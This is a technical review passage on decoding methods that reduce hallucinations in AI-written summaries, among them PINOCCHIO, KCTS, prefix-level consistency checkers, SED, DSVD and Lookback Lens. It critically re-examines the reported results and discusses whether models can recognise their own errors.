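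Scoring the prefix alone would avoid the problem, but a checker designed for complete summaries handles fragments poorly, and Wan and colleagues gained little from this approach. Harary and colleagues instead trained a checker on unfinished text, and using it improved the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's consistency by nearly twice as much as lookahead did.

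## Checking unfinished text and backing up

An ordinary checker compares complete claims with a source, so judging half a sentence needs a different definition of support. Harary and colleagues count a prefix as entailed if some sensible completion of it would follow from the source. "The climber raised" passes because it could continue "£4,000 for a children's hospice", which matches the source, even if the model is about to write "£40,000". Once the model writes the wrong sum, that prefix and every longer one that contains it fail.

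This definition ties an error to the words that introduce it. Unlike lookahead, a prefix check doesn't penalize correct words for a mistake the model might make later, but it also gives no early warning. The prefix "A woman from Leeds has climbed Kilimanjaro," is well supported, so the check can detect a problem only when the model proposes "Africa's". If every other candidate at that point is bad too, the decoder has to go back or give up.

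### Tracing each word to the source

PINOCCHIO, a modified beam search, can check an unfinished summary and back up. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) designed it for BART in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*. They suspected that BART makes up details because its training summaries nearly always include them. In a sample of 43 summaries about football transfers, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position, although the articles often leave these out. For one such article, BART wrote that Cheltenham Town had signed "midfielder Scott Graham on loan". The player was Brian Graham, a striker who joined on a free transfer. BART gave a higher probability to a wrong position than to a summary that didn't mention his position.

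With a beam of $k$ partial summaries, each step of PINOCCHIO works like this:

1. The decoder lists the $2k$ most probable extensions, leaving out any path it has already rejected.
2. It checks the new token in each extension and rejects those that fail.
3. If any extensions pass, it keeps the best $k$ and continues as in ordinary beam search.
4. If none passes, it deletes the last token of every partial summary, blocks the deleted paths and counts one backtrack.
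5. If it needs to backtrack again after reaching a set limit, it stops and produces no summary.

PINOCCHIO uses eight yes-or-no checks to decide whether a token has enough support. Two measure BART's confidence, for example by testing whether the entropy of the output distribution is below a threshold. Four search for the token, or a word with a similar meaning, in the source passages that get most of BART's attention. The other two let common words through, including any word among the top five predictions of a separate language model, RoBERTa. A token presumably doesn't have to pass all eight, since one check fails every capitalized word, which would rule out names. Nearly all the signals come from BART itself, so the method is mostly self-verification.

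In one article, police described some tablets as "as yet unidentified" and warned of their "potential dangers". BART's summary called them "potentially lethal" ecstasy tablets and attributed that description to the police. With PINOCCHIO, the summary referred to an "unidentified" drug.

King and colleagues set the system's thresholds by hand after inspecting about 20 examples from each dataset. On XSum, BART generated unsupported first names so persistently that they added a rule to replace them with "Mr" or "Ms". In preliminary tests, the settings for BART did not work for PEGASUS.

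### How much of the gain comes from writing nothing

King and colleagues report that PINOCCHIO improved consistency by an average of 67% over BART with ordinary beam search on two datasets, XSum and their own Scientific Concept Description (SCD). In SCD, a model describes a scientific concept using papers that discuss it. Annotators rated each output from 1 to 5, with one annotator per output.

| | XSum, beam search | XSum, PINOCCHIO | SCD, beam search | SCD, PINOCCHIO |
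|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries rated | 282 | 211 | 268 | 207 |
| Share fully consistent | 28.7% | 42.2% | 20.9% | 39.6% |
| Number fully consistent | 81 | 89 | 56 | 82 |
| Average consistency | 3.91 | 4.19 | 3.61 | 4.08 |
| Average fluency | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

The 67% gain is in the share of each system's written summaries that were fully consistent, which rose by 47% on XSum and 89% on SCD. But PINOCCHIO wrote nothing for about a quarter of the inputs, which raises the share even if the remaining summaries are no better. The number of fully consistent summaries rose by only 10% on XSum and 46% on SCD, or 28% on average. By this count, abstaining accounts for more than half of the reported gain.

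PINOCCHIO tended to abstain on inputs where BART's summaries scored lower, on average 0.44 points below BART's overall average on XSum and 0.30 below on SCD. On the inputs that PINOCCHIO did summarize, BART must therefore have averaged about 4.06 and 3.70. PINOCCHIO averaged 4.19 and 4.08, so its changes to the text raised scores by about 0.13 points on XSum and 0.38 on SCD. It does improve on beam search, but only by a small amount on news, and its summaries are slightly less fluent.

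PINOCCHIO rarely backed up in the summaries it completed. It did so an average of 0.15 times per summary on XSum and 0.23 times on SCD, so most of the changes came from rejecting a token while the beam still held an acceptable one. On CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries copy more of the source, it backed up only 0.0003 times per summary, and the ROUGE scores did not change.

Matching words to the source also misses errors of meaning. Among 20 inconsistent SCD outputs, about a fifth had a faulty paraphrase or an omission that changed the meaning, such as confusing a long history of use for some purpose with being "the model of choice" for it.

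### How far to go back

PINOCCHIO deletes one token at a time, although a sentence may have gone wrong several words earlier. Programs that write code have a better way to find such errors, because they can run what they have written. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a decoder tests a program after each statement. When a test fails, the decoder first returns to the line with the reported error. If the program fails twice in a row at the same place, the decoder uses the model's uncertainty to choose a different point to return to. It also lowers the scores of paths that have already failed to avoid repeating them.

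A summary can't be run like a program, so the decoder has to rely on a less certain check. The decoder in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) waits until the model has finished naming an object before judging the name. If the name looks unsupported, the decoder restores the model's saved state from just before the name, blocks the word and its synonyms, and writes again from there. A strict threshold removes more hallucinations but also more correct details. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) describes a method that flags risky tokens in a partial response and resamples only those.

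None of these three experiments measured summaries. But waiting for a complete phrase before checking it would suit a summarizer, because "£40" could be the full, correct amount or the start of "£40,000".

### Training a detector to find where an error begins

A decoder can replace fixed rules with a classifier trained to recognize unsupported prefixes, but labeling the training prefixes correctly is difficult. If a training program cuts off an inconsistent summary at a random point, the fragment keeps the label "inconsistent" even when the cut has removed the error. For example, "The climber raised" would be labeled inconsistent because the full sentence gave the wrong sum.

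In *KCTS*, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) labeled every token 1 until the first error and 0 from there on. To create errors in summaries, they cut off a reference summary at a random point and had Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, finish it at a high temperature. They labeled every token of the new ending 0. Some of those endings may have been correct, but the average score on an automatic consistency measure fell from 0.88 to 0.36, so most of the labels were probably right.

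Their detector is Flan-T5 with a small set of extra weights, 0.21% of the model's size, which they can switch on or off. It is therefore not fully separate from the summarizer, but it isn't pure self-verification either, because it needs its own training.

KCTS, short for Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search, uses the detector to explore possible continuations before it chooses a token. Each simulation follows a path of tokens to the edge of the tree, adds up to 50 possible next tokens and scores the prefix with the detector. The score then updates the average for every token on the path. To decide which token to explore next, the search gives each one a priority:

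$$\text{priority}_i = \bar{g}_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_i}$$

Here $\bar{g}_i$ is the average detector score of the simulations that passed through token $i$, and $P_i$ is the token's probability. The search has visited the token $n_i$ times and the point before it $N$ times. A larger $c$ gives more weight to probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. The experiments set $c$ to 3.

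Suppose that after 15 simulations, the search has tried "Africa's" (probability 0.40) ten times with an average score of 0.2, and "eleven" (0.30) five times with an average of 0.9. Their priorities are 0.62 and 1.48, so the next simulation explores "eleven". After 50 simulations, the decoder adds the most visited token to the summary and begins a new search for the next token. A 64-token summary takes 3,200 simulations, each of which runs both the language model and the detector.

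Choi and colleagues compared KCTS on CNN/DailyMail with four other guided decoders: FUDGE, NADO, KWD and MCTS. The first three score each candidate token once, without a tree search. FUDGE and MCTS use a detector trained on randomly cut text. NADO's detector was trained on texts in which every token has the same label as the whole text. KWD and KCTS use the new detector. MFMA and UniEval are automatic consistency metrics.

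| | Detector | Tree search | MFMA | UniEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 alone | none | no | 64.55 | 86.02 | 24.02 |
| FUDGE | random cuts | no | 71.35 | 90.61 | 24.83 |
| NADO | whole-text labels | no | 72.01 | 93.72 | 26.22 |
| MCTS | random cuts | yes | 71.28 | 94.28 | 25.85 |
| KWD | first error | no | 85.11 | 96.64 | 27.20 |
| KCTS | first error | yes | 85.36 | 96.03 | 28.10 |

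The new labels raised the MFMA score by about 14 points compared with random cuts, with or without a tree search. With the new detector, the search changed both consistency scores by less than one point. KWD therefore gives nearly the same consistency as the tree search while running the language model once per token instead of 50 times, although the detector still has to score up to 50 candidates.

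Three raters also scored summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. For support from the source, KCTS averaged 2.97, FUDGE 2.90 and Flan-T5 alone 2.60. For completeness, KCTS averaged 2.40 and Flan-T5 alone 2.13, so KCTS did not gain consistency by leaving more out. However, two of the three raters had co-written the paper.

The results don't show whether KCTS beats beam search. Flan-T5 without KCTS used nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.95, so some of its deficit relative to KCTS may come from random sampling.

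A decoder may not need to check the whole text. In a dialogue task, Choi and colleagues applied KCTS to only the first five tokens of each reply and generated the rest without it. This raised UniEval's score for support from 75.70 to 85.87, while checking all 32 tokens raised it to 91.78. They did not repeat this test on summaries.

### Accuracy on half-written sentences

Harary and colleagues drew their test data from summaries in which the location of each error was known. For RAGTruth, people marked the errors in machine-written summaries. SummEdits pairs a faithful summary with an edited version, so the words that differ show where an inconsistent edit begins and ends.

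Every prefix that ends before the first error counts as supported, and every prefix that includes the whole error counts as unsupported. If the error in "The climber raised £40,000 for a children's hospice" is the amount, "The climber raised" is supported and "The climber raised £40,000 for" is not. Prefixes that end partway through an error get no label, because the annotations don't show at which token the text became wrong. Labels are therefore often missing at the first token of an error, where a decoder should ideally reject it. The errors averaged 11.8 tokens in RAGTruth and 4.2 in SummEdits.

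Harary and colleagues used GPT-4 to create training data by marking the first error in existing machine-written summaries and writing new summaries with subtle errors, such as changing a parliament's 120 members to 170. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on complete texts to produce MiniTrue, then trained its last layer on prefixes to produce MiniTruePrefixes. MiniTruePrefixes reads the source and a prefix, and outputs a probability $p$ that the source supports the prefix.

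The F1 scores below combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of rejected prefixes that contain an error, and recall is the share of prefixes containing an error that the checker rejects. The first row shows the score a program would get by rejecting every prefix.

| | SummEdits prefixes | RAGTruth prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every prefix | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
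| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The two columns differ so much partly because half of the SummEdits prefixes contain an error, compared with 8% in RAGTruth. Real summaries are closer to RAGTruth, since most prefixes of a mostly faithful summary contain no errors. If precision and recall were both 47.6%, the checker would miss just over half of the faulty prefixes, and just over half of its rejections would be wrong.

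Short prefixes are the hardest to check. When less than a third of the sentence was present, MiniTruePrefixes had an F1 score of 27.0 and MiniTrue had 4.9.

Harary and colleagues examined 30 missed errors and 30 false alarms from RAGTruth and judged an incomplete prefix to be the main cause of only five of the 60. Ten of the missed errors shared many words or structures with the source. Thirteen of the false alarms required an inference, and four involved a paraphrase. A decoder that follows this checker may therefore favour the source's wording over a correct rephrasing.

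### Lowering the score of a doubtful token

At each step, the decoder adds each likely next token to the prefix and checks the result. If $p_i$, the probability of support with token $i$ added, is below 0.5, it adjusts the token's logit $\ell_i$:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \lambda \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

The logarithm is negative when $p_i$ is below 0.5, so the adjustment is a penalty. Tokens with a higher $p_i$ keep their original logit. Suppose an unsupported token has a logit of 3.0 and $p_i$ = 0.1, and a supported one has a logit of 2.0. With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, which lowers the unsupported token's logit to 0.80. The unsupported token was 2.7 times as probable as the supported one before the penalty, but the supported token is now 3.3 times as probable as the unsupported one.

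The experiments used $\lambda$ = 5, which makes the rule close to a ban. The same token's score would fall to about −8, and the token would lose to the supported one even at $p$ = 0.44.

When Harary and colleagues raised the cutoff below which the penalty applies from 0.5 to 0.7 in tuning, consistency on XSum fell from 76.30 to 60.23. This happened because the formula then gives a token with $p$ = 0.6 a bonus but leaves one with $p$ = 0.9 unchanged, so the decoder can prefer the less certain token. Adjusting every token removed this distortion and gave the highest consistency, 79.40, but lowered ROUGE-L from 13.58 to 12.08. The researchers chose 0.5 to avoid that loss.

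Unlike PINOCCHIO, this decoder never deletes text. It keeps three partial summaries in a beam, so it can drop one that has gone wrong if another is better. But if every continuation of a partial summary gets the same penalty, turning the logits into probabilities cancels the penalty, so the decoder has no signal that it has reached a dead end.

### Results with models of three sizes

Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 articles from each news dataset, using instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. "Plain" means the decoder had no check. The consistency scores again come from the large version of MiniCheck, and time is in seconds per summary.

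| | Consistency | ROUGE-L | MAUVE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | |
| 1B, plain | 66.7 | 14.4 | 91.4 | 1.74 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 12.8 | 89.4 | 114.1 |
| 1B, CAD | 70.1 | 12.4 | 90.8 | 13.3 |
| 1B, prefix check | 74.8 | 13.6 | 89.6 | 4.84 |
| 3B, plain | 76.2 | 14.3 | 91.6 | 3.10 |
| 3B, prefix check | 82.4 | 14.1 | 91.2 | 5.43 |
| 8B, plain | 81.5 | 14.9 | 91.3 | 5.30 |
| 8B, prefix check | 87.0 | 14.5 | 91.3 | 7.23 |
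| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | |
| 1B, plain | 71.7 | 18.9 | 79.6 | 1.93 |
| 1B, lookahead | 75.9 | 17.9 | 79.1 | 158.9 |
| 1B, CAD | 75.5 | 20.4 | 79.4 | 20.0 |
| 1B, prefix check | 79.2 | 19.8 | 79.1 | 5.67 |
| 3B, plain | 80.1 | 18.9 | 79.3 | 4.46 |
| 3B, prefix check | 85.8 | 19.0 | 79.1 | 7.18 |
| 8B, plain | 87.9 | 19.0 | 79.4 | 6.76 |
| 8B, prefix check | 90.8 | 18.9 | 79.1 | 9.20 |

The check improved consistency by 2.9 to 8.1 points in all six comparisons with plain decoding. Standard errors were 0.6 or less, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Fluency, as measured by MAUVE, hardly changed except for the smallest model on XSum. ROUGE-L fell slightly on XSum, where the reference summaries contain unsupported details.

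The only clear reason to prefer the 3B model with the check to the 8B model is that it uses half the memory. Harary and colleagues say it also matches the 8B model's faithfulness and running time, but this is only partly true. On XSum, the checked 3B model led by 82.4 to 81.5, a gap small enough to be chance, and GPT-4 rated it slightly lower, at 3.59 out of 5 compared with 3.63. On CNN/DailyMail, it trailed by 85.8 to 87.9. It was also slightly slower on both datasets.

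The check is harder to justify for the smallest model, because the plain 3B model was more consistent than the checked 1B model on both datasets and took less time. The check makes most sense for the 8B model, where it raised consistency by 5.5 points on XSum and 2.9 on CNN/DailyMail and increased running time by about 36%. In tests with OLMo, another family of models, the larger model, 7B, gained less. Its consistency rose by 2.3 points on XSum and 2.4 on CNN/DailyMail, and its running time rose by about 43%.

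The prefix check ran 24 to 28 times as fast as lookahead because it doesn't have to generate an ending for each candidate. The checker also stores its computation for the source and existing prefix, so each candidate (about six per step on average) adds only one token to process. The prefix check was faster than CAD too, although CAD's times in this experiment look too high.

Lookahead used MiniTrue as its checker, without the extra training on prefixes that MiniTruePrefixes received. When Harary and colleagues used MiniTrue to check prefixes directly, the 1B model scored 72.4 for consistency on XSum, compared with 70.9 for lookahead and 74.8 with MiniTruePrefixes. The better checker therefore accounts for 2.4 points of the 3.9-point lead over lookahead, and dropping the provisional endings accounts for the other 1.5.

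All these scores are automatic, and one of the paper's examples suggests that a worse summary can score higher. According to the article, a goalkeeper called Pidgeley had been playing for Leatherhead and could make his debut for Forest Green on Friday. The plain summary says that he plays for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as a hallucination. The checked summary omits his move to Forest Green and calls him a "Leatherhead player", although Leatherhead is his former club.

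### Whether the baseline was beam search

The paper defines its "vanilla" baseline only as standard generation without intervention. An appendix gives a beam size of three for the reported results, but it is unclear whether this applies to the baseline. At least one method, CAD, used nucleus sampling instead.

The answer could change the size of the gain a lot. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues found that beam search scored 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding on XSum and 19 points higher than unrestricted sampling. They used a different metric, but gaps of that size could account for part or all of the 6.2 points that the check added to the 3B model's score.

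One result is weak evidence that the plain model didn't use random sampling. When MiniTrue checked prefixes for the 8B model on XSum, consistency was 79.7, below the plain model's 81.5. A beam search would normally beat random sampling even with a mediocre check, but a bad check with a heavy penalty can itself lower consistency. The result also doesn't rule out greedy decoding, so the experiment can't establish an advantage over beam search.

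The comparison between the two checkers doesn't depend on the baseline, because only the checker changed. On XSum, training the checker on prefixes added 2.4 points for the 1B model, 3.2 for the 3B model and 7.3 for the 8B model.

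## Letting the model judge its own continuations

Harary and colleagues needed a second model to check each prefix, but the model that writes the summary can also supply the check. Self-Evaluation Decoding has that model assess whether a continuation is right, Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding reads its hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes for each token), and Lookback Lens measures how much it attends to the source. Only Lookback Lens was tested on summaries, so the evidence on the other two is indirect.

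### Asking the model for a verdict

Self-Evaluation Decoding (SED) intervenes only where the model is uncertain about the next token. Luo, Han and colleagues, who introduced it in *SED*, offer two tests of uncertainty. One test counts a position as uncertain if its entropy is at least 2.25. The other does so if the second most probable token is at least 0.8 times as probable as the most probable token, or if the most probable token has a probability of 0.2 or less.

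At an uncertain position, the decoder takes the five most probable tokens and has the model complete an answer from each. It then asks the model to judge each completed answer with the letter Y or N, and reads the probability of Y. The score of a candidate token combines this self-evaluation with the token's own probability:

$$s = \alpha\, p_{\text{self-evaluation}} + (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{token}}$$

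Suppose that the model has written "A woman from Leeds has climbed Kilimanjaro," and this time gives "Africa's" a probability of 0.5 and "eleven" a probability of 0.4. The ratio is 0.8, just enough to trigger the check. With $\alpha$ = 0.8 and invented self-evaluations, the scores are:

| | "Africa's" | "eleven" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Self-evaluation of the completed text | 0.3 | 0.7 |
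| Combined score | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 |

Greedy decoding would choose "Africa's", but SED chooses "eleven". The procedure is a form of lookahead in which the writing model replaces the external checker.

Luo and colleagues built SED for question answering and tested it on three datasets. XieZhi consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA of questions that the model answers from supplied documents. These are the percentages of correct answers, using the ratio test for SED and a beam of three for beam search:

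| | XieZhi | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, greedy | 27.2 | 73.5 | 22.5 |
| Falcon 7B, beam search | 29.2 | 73.6 | 21.6 |
| Falcon 7B, SED | 33.8 | 75.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, greedy | 31.2 | 80.4 | 37.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, beam search | 33.6 | 80.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, SED | 41.5 | 82.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 7B, greedy | 32.3 | 84.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 7B, beam search | 33.0 | 84.8 | 48.0 |
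| Gemma 7B, SED | 33.0 | 86.5 | 51.0 |

SED beat beam search in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. Its lead was only 1.4 to 1.7 points on HotpotQA, which is the closest of the three datasets to summarization because the evidence is in the input. With 1,000 questions per dataset, a lead of that size could be due to chance for any one model, though SED led with all three.

One of the paper's HotpotQA examples also shows a gain unrelated to consistency. The question asks what distinction a certain former basketball player holds. Greedy decoding correctly identified him as Muggsy Bogues but didn't state the distinction. SED added that he was the shortest player in NBA history. Both outputs agreed with the supplied documents.

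The method needs training because an ordinary chat model is often a poor judge. Luo and colleagues had several other language models answer the training questions and labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. They then fine-tuned the model both to judge these answers and to answer questions itself. This training improved the model even without SED. With greedy decoding, for example, Llama 2 scored 37.2% on GSM8K, compared with 32.6% for a version trained for the same number of steps on answering alone. The table above compares decoders on the same trained model, so the differences between them don't include this improvement.

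Better judges improved Llama 2's results more. When the score depended entirely on the verdict ($\alpha$ = 1), Llama 2 reached 38.0% on XieZhi by judging its own answers and 62.0% when the larger Yi 34B judged them. But Yi 34B reached 66.5% by answering the questions directly, and the three other outside judges also did better on their own than Llama 2 did with their verdicts.

SED also depends on provisional endings that resemble what the decoder later generates. On GSM8K, again with $\alpha$ = 1, Llama 2 scored 41.6% when greedy decoding produced both the endings and the answer. When beam search produced the endings instead, the score was 37.8%, hardly better than with plain greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues suspected that the same mismatch explained why beam-search endings failed to improve lookahead on XSum.

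To limit computation, SED checks at most five positions per answer. That still means up to 25 provisional answers and 25 verdicts, although lookahead with five candidates at every step would need about 300 endings for a 60-token summary. The limit would suit summarization poorly. Luo and colleagues favour early positions because early tokens affect more of the text, but a summary can go wrong in its last few words, as in "The climber raised £40,000". Many uncertain positions in a summary are also harmless choices of wording. Van der Poel and colleagues found that even supported tokens had an average entropy of 2.39, above SED's threshold, so a summarizer would need a different setting.

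### Detecting errors after the model has written them

In *DSVD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared checking before a model answers with checking afterwards. They trained classifiers on the last layer of Vicuna 7B, a chat model, to predict whether its answer to a question would be correct. One classifier used hidden states from the question alone, and the other used hidden states from the model's answer. The scores are AUROC, the percentage of the time that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so guessing scores 50.

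| | From the question | From the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.86 | 87.21 |
| CoQA | 62.98 | 76.88 |
| TriviaQA | 68.33 | 75.66 |

Guo and colleagues call this pattern delayed awareness of hallucinations. The result is a good reason to check text after the model writes it instead of predicting hallucinations beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the model is aware of anything, because the second classifier has more information, just as a human marker would do better after reading the answer than after reading only the question. The test covers whole answers, whereas a decoder has to detect an error within a few tokens.

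Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding (DSVD) attaches a small neural network, or probe, to every layer of the model. At each token, it averages the probes' outputs and turns the average into a probability that the model is hallucinating. The probes learn from the model's own answers to factual questions. If an answer is wrong, the training program finds the position where the correct answer would have been most probable and labels it as the start of the hallucination. In the paper's example, the model attributes a Toyota truck to Suzuki, so the label should fall about where "Suzuki" begins.

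During generation, DSVD works like this:

1. It writes greedily and keeps the probe results for the last ten tokens.
2. If any result is above 0.5, it deletes the last ten tokens.
3. It uses beam search to write five replacements of 20 tokens each.
4. It keeps the replacement with the best penalized score, clears the stored results and continues.

Deleting ten tokens compensates for late detection. Guo and colleagues found that, on average, the probes located hallucinations slightly after their start. The delay lets the probes process a whole phrase, such as "New Zealand", instead of only its first word.

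The penalized score of a replacement adds up, over its tokens,

$$\log p(\text{token}) - \alpha \log z$$

where $z$ is the hallucination probability from the probes and $\alpha$ = 0.1. Since $\log z$ is negative, the second part is a bonus that shrinks as the risk grows. Take two replacements that differ in risk at three tokens, with $z$ = 0.05 in one and 0.6 in the other. The safer one gains 3 × 0.1 × log(0.6/0.05) = 0.75, so the riskier one wins only if the model considers it more than twice as probable. Clearing the stored results stops the decoder from rewriting the same passage for ever, but it also means that an error in the replacement can't trigger another rollback.

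### How much DSVD improves

DSVD's test on longer text used biographies that the models wrote from memory. The scores are the percentages of individual facts that were correct:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.6 | 35.9 | 25.6 |
| DSVD | 33.3 | 37.7 | 28.1 |
| DSVD without the penalty | 33.1 | 37.1 | 26.9 |
| DSVD with a ratio test instead of probes | 31.2 | 36.4 | 25.1 |

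The gains over greedy decoding were 0.7, 1.8 and 2.5 points, and at least half of each remained without the penalty. Much of the benefit therefore came from rewriting flagged passages with beam search. Guo and colleagues did not compare DSVD with beam search over the whole text, so some of the gain might be possible without probes.

The probes seem to choose better places to rewrite than a test borrowed from SED, which triggers a rollback when the second most probable token is at least 0.7 times as probable as the first. When this test replaced the probes (last row), two of the three models did worse than with greedy decoding. SED also has the model judge completed answers, so this result doesn't show how well the full method works.

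DSVD adds little decoding time because its probes reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway. With Llama 3 8B, decoding took 5% longer than greedy decoding without rollbacks and about 20% longer with ten. Having the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer took more than five times as long as greedy decoding.

On short factual questions, DSVD's gains over greedy decoding were mostly between 0.5 and 2 points. One of the corrections presented as an example is still mostly wrong. When asked for Joaquín Eufrasio Guzmán's occupation, Llama 3 described him as a Mexican-American artist. DSVD changed this to a Mexican politician who governed the state of Sinaloa from 2011 to 2017. The new text contains the reference answer, "politician", but Guzmán was a nineteenth-century president of El Salvador. In a summary, the invented dates and office would count as hallucinations.

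None of DSVD's tests involved summaries. Its probes were trained to detect errors in recalled facts and may miss a figure copied incorrectly from the source article. Rolling back ten tokens would also be drastic on XSum, where that is about a third of a typical summary. Retraining the probes on summaries with marked errors would address the first problem, and a shorter rollback window might address the second.

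### Whether a model can recognize its own errors

SED and DSVD both assume that a model can reject a continuation it has just rated highly. But if a model wrote "Africa's highest mountain" because it rated the phrase as plausible, it may rate the phrase just as plausible when asked to check it. Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from checking their own solutions is consistent with this concern.

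*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this tendency on questions about medical images. It compared how readily six models accepted their own wrong answers and those of other models, adjusting for how often each model accepts answers in general and how convincing its errors are. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers, these ratios correspond to accepting about 50% to 79% of comparable errors of its own.

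Stronger models can also struggle to find their own errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. It was also more likely to accept correct steps when they were its own, which suggests that it is generally more lenient towards familiar text. Part of the difficulty comes from the errors themselves, though, since all three models found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

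*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B can use the activations just after an answer to predict whether the model will catch its own mistake. On wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.646 for a prediction from the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence. The activations therefore contain information about errors that the output probabilities don't, which is what DSVD relies on.

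The same experiments found that Qwen was strongly biased towards accepting its own answers. When the researchers presented wrong answers from elsewhere, it changed its answer in 75% of cases if the wrong answer was hard to dismiss, 93% if it was easy to dismiss and 99% if it was unrelated to the question. Plausibility clearly matters, and a model's own errors are, almost by definition, the wrong answers most plausible to it. This could explain much of the apparent favouritism in *Verification Mirage*.

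Self-checking also has to outperform signals that take less computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that having the model judge its answer in a second pass was often much more informative than using the answer's average log probability per token. The advantage was considerably smaller when the second pass was compared with a better score from the first pass. The paper suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but still miss a fluent answer that is false. This is discouraging for summarization, because unsupported details in summaries are usually fluent.

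How the decoder uses the verdict also matters. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested four signals from a single 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. The model's verdict on its own answer worked well in most settings, but no signal was best with every decoding method. They also improved the verdict by inserting a countdown from 50 to 1 before it, which gives the model more tokens to process without making it write out any reasoning. The countdown worked better than a row of dots. SED also reads its verdict from a single token, so a countdown might help there.

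Training can make a model a better judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training made small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions to reasoning problems, and that the trained models could also check solutions by others. In question answering, *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training that used questions from only one dataset but reduced wrong answers on several. This training also kept more correct answers than a method that declines to answer when a probe suggests the model lacks the knowledge.

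Most of these tests require a model to recall a fact or solve a problem, whereas a summarizer can check its text against the source. It could reject "£40,000" after finding "£4,000" in the article, even if it would make the same mistake when writing the summary again. Errors should therefore be easier to recognize in summarization, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Using a signal from earlier layers

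In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) accept the objection to self-checking, arguing that a model can't easily correct a confident error when the check uses the same internal representations as the writing. To get around this, their decoder, DESCAPE, takes its signal from a block of seven layers, before the model reaches its final prediction.

The signal is how far a token's log probability drops when one component of these layers is switched off. A large drop means that the token depends heavily on that component, which seems to help the model recall facts. Names and numbers depend on it more than words such as "the", and hallucinated tokens produce unusually large drops more often than correct ones. Running the model twice at every step would be slow, so a probe estimates the drop from a single run. The decoder then penalizes tokens with a very high estimate and gives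 a bonus to those in a middle range. This makes decoding about 10% slower.

Unlike Guo and colleagues, they included beam search among their baselines. These are the scores on biographies:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

DESCAPE beat beam search by 22 points with Llama and did slightly worse than it with the other two models. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the score measures only the share of facts that are correct, so a decoder can raise it by making fewer and safer claims. On two sets of trivia questions, Llama gave fewer exactly correct answers with DESCAPE than with beam search, 1.8% versus 7.7% on one set and 39.8% versus 53.6% on the other.

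The main results cover questions and biographies, where a model has to use its memory. A summarizer might need the opposite rule for some tokens. If a phrase such as "Africa's highest mountain" depends on the layers that recall facts, that could be a sign that the phrase didn't come from the article. DESCAPE's bonus for moderate dependence could then reward an extrinsic hallucination.

### Measuring attention to the source

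Lookback Lens uses a signal that relates directly to the source. When a language model predicts a token, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which control how much each one contributes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, reasoned that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own recent words at the expense of the source. For each head, they calculate

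$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{source}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{source}}$ is the average weight per source token and $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight per generated token. Because these are averages, the ratio is not the share of attention that goes to the source. If a head gives 60% of its attention to an article of 400 tokens and 40% to a summary of ten tokens so far, the averages are 0.0015 and 0.04, and the ratio is only 0.036.

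Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which makes 1,024 ratios per token. A linear classifier averages each ratio over a stretch of text and estimates the probability that the stretch is faithful. The classifier learned to associate faithful output with more attention to the source in some heads and more attention to the generated text in others, and it worked worse when Chuang and colleagues kept only one of these two types. They suspect that some heads keep the text faithful to the source while others keep it consistent with itself.

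The decoder can't use the classifier to choose between single tokens, because all the candidates at one step come from the same attention pattern. It therefore samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, scores them, adds the best one to the summary and repeats.

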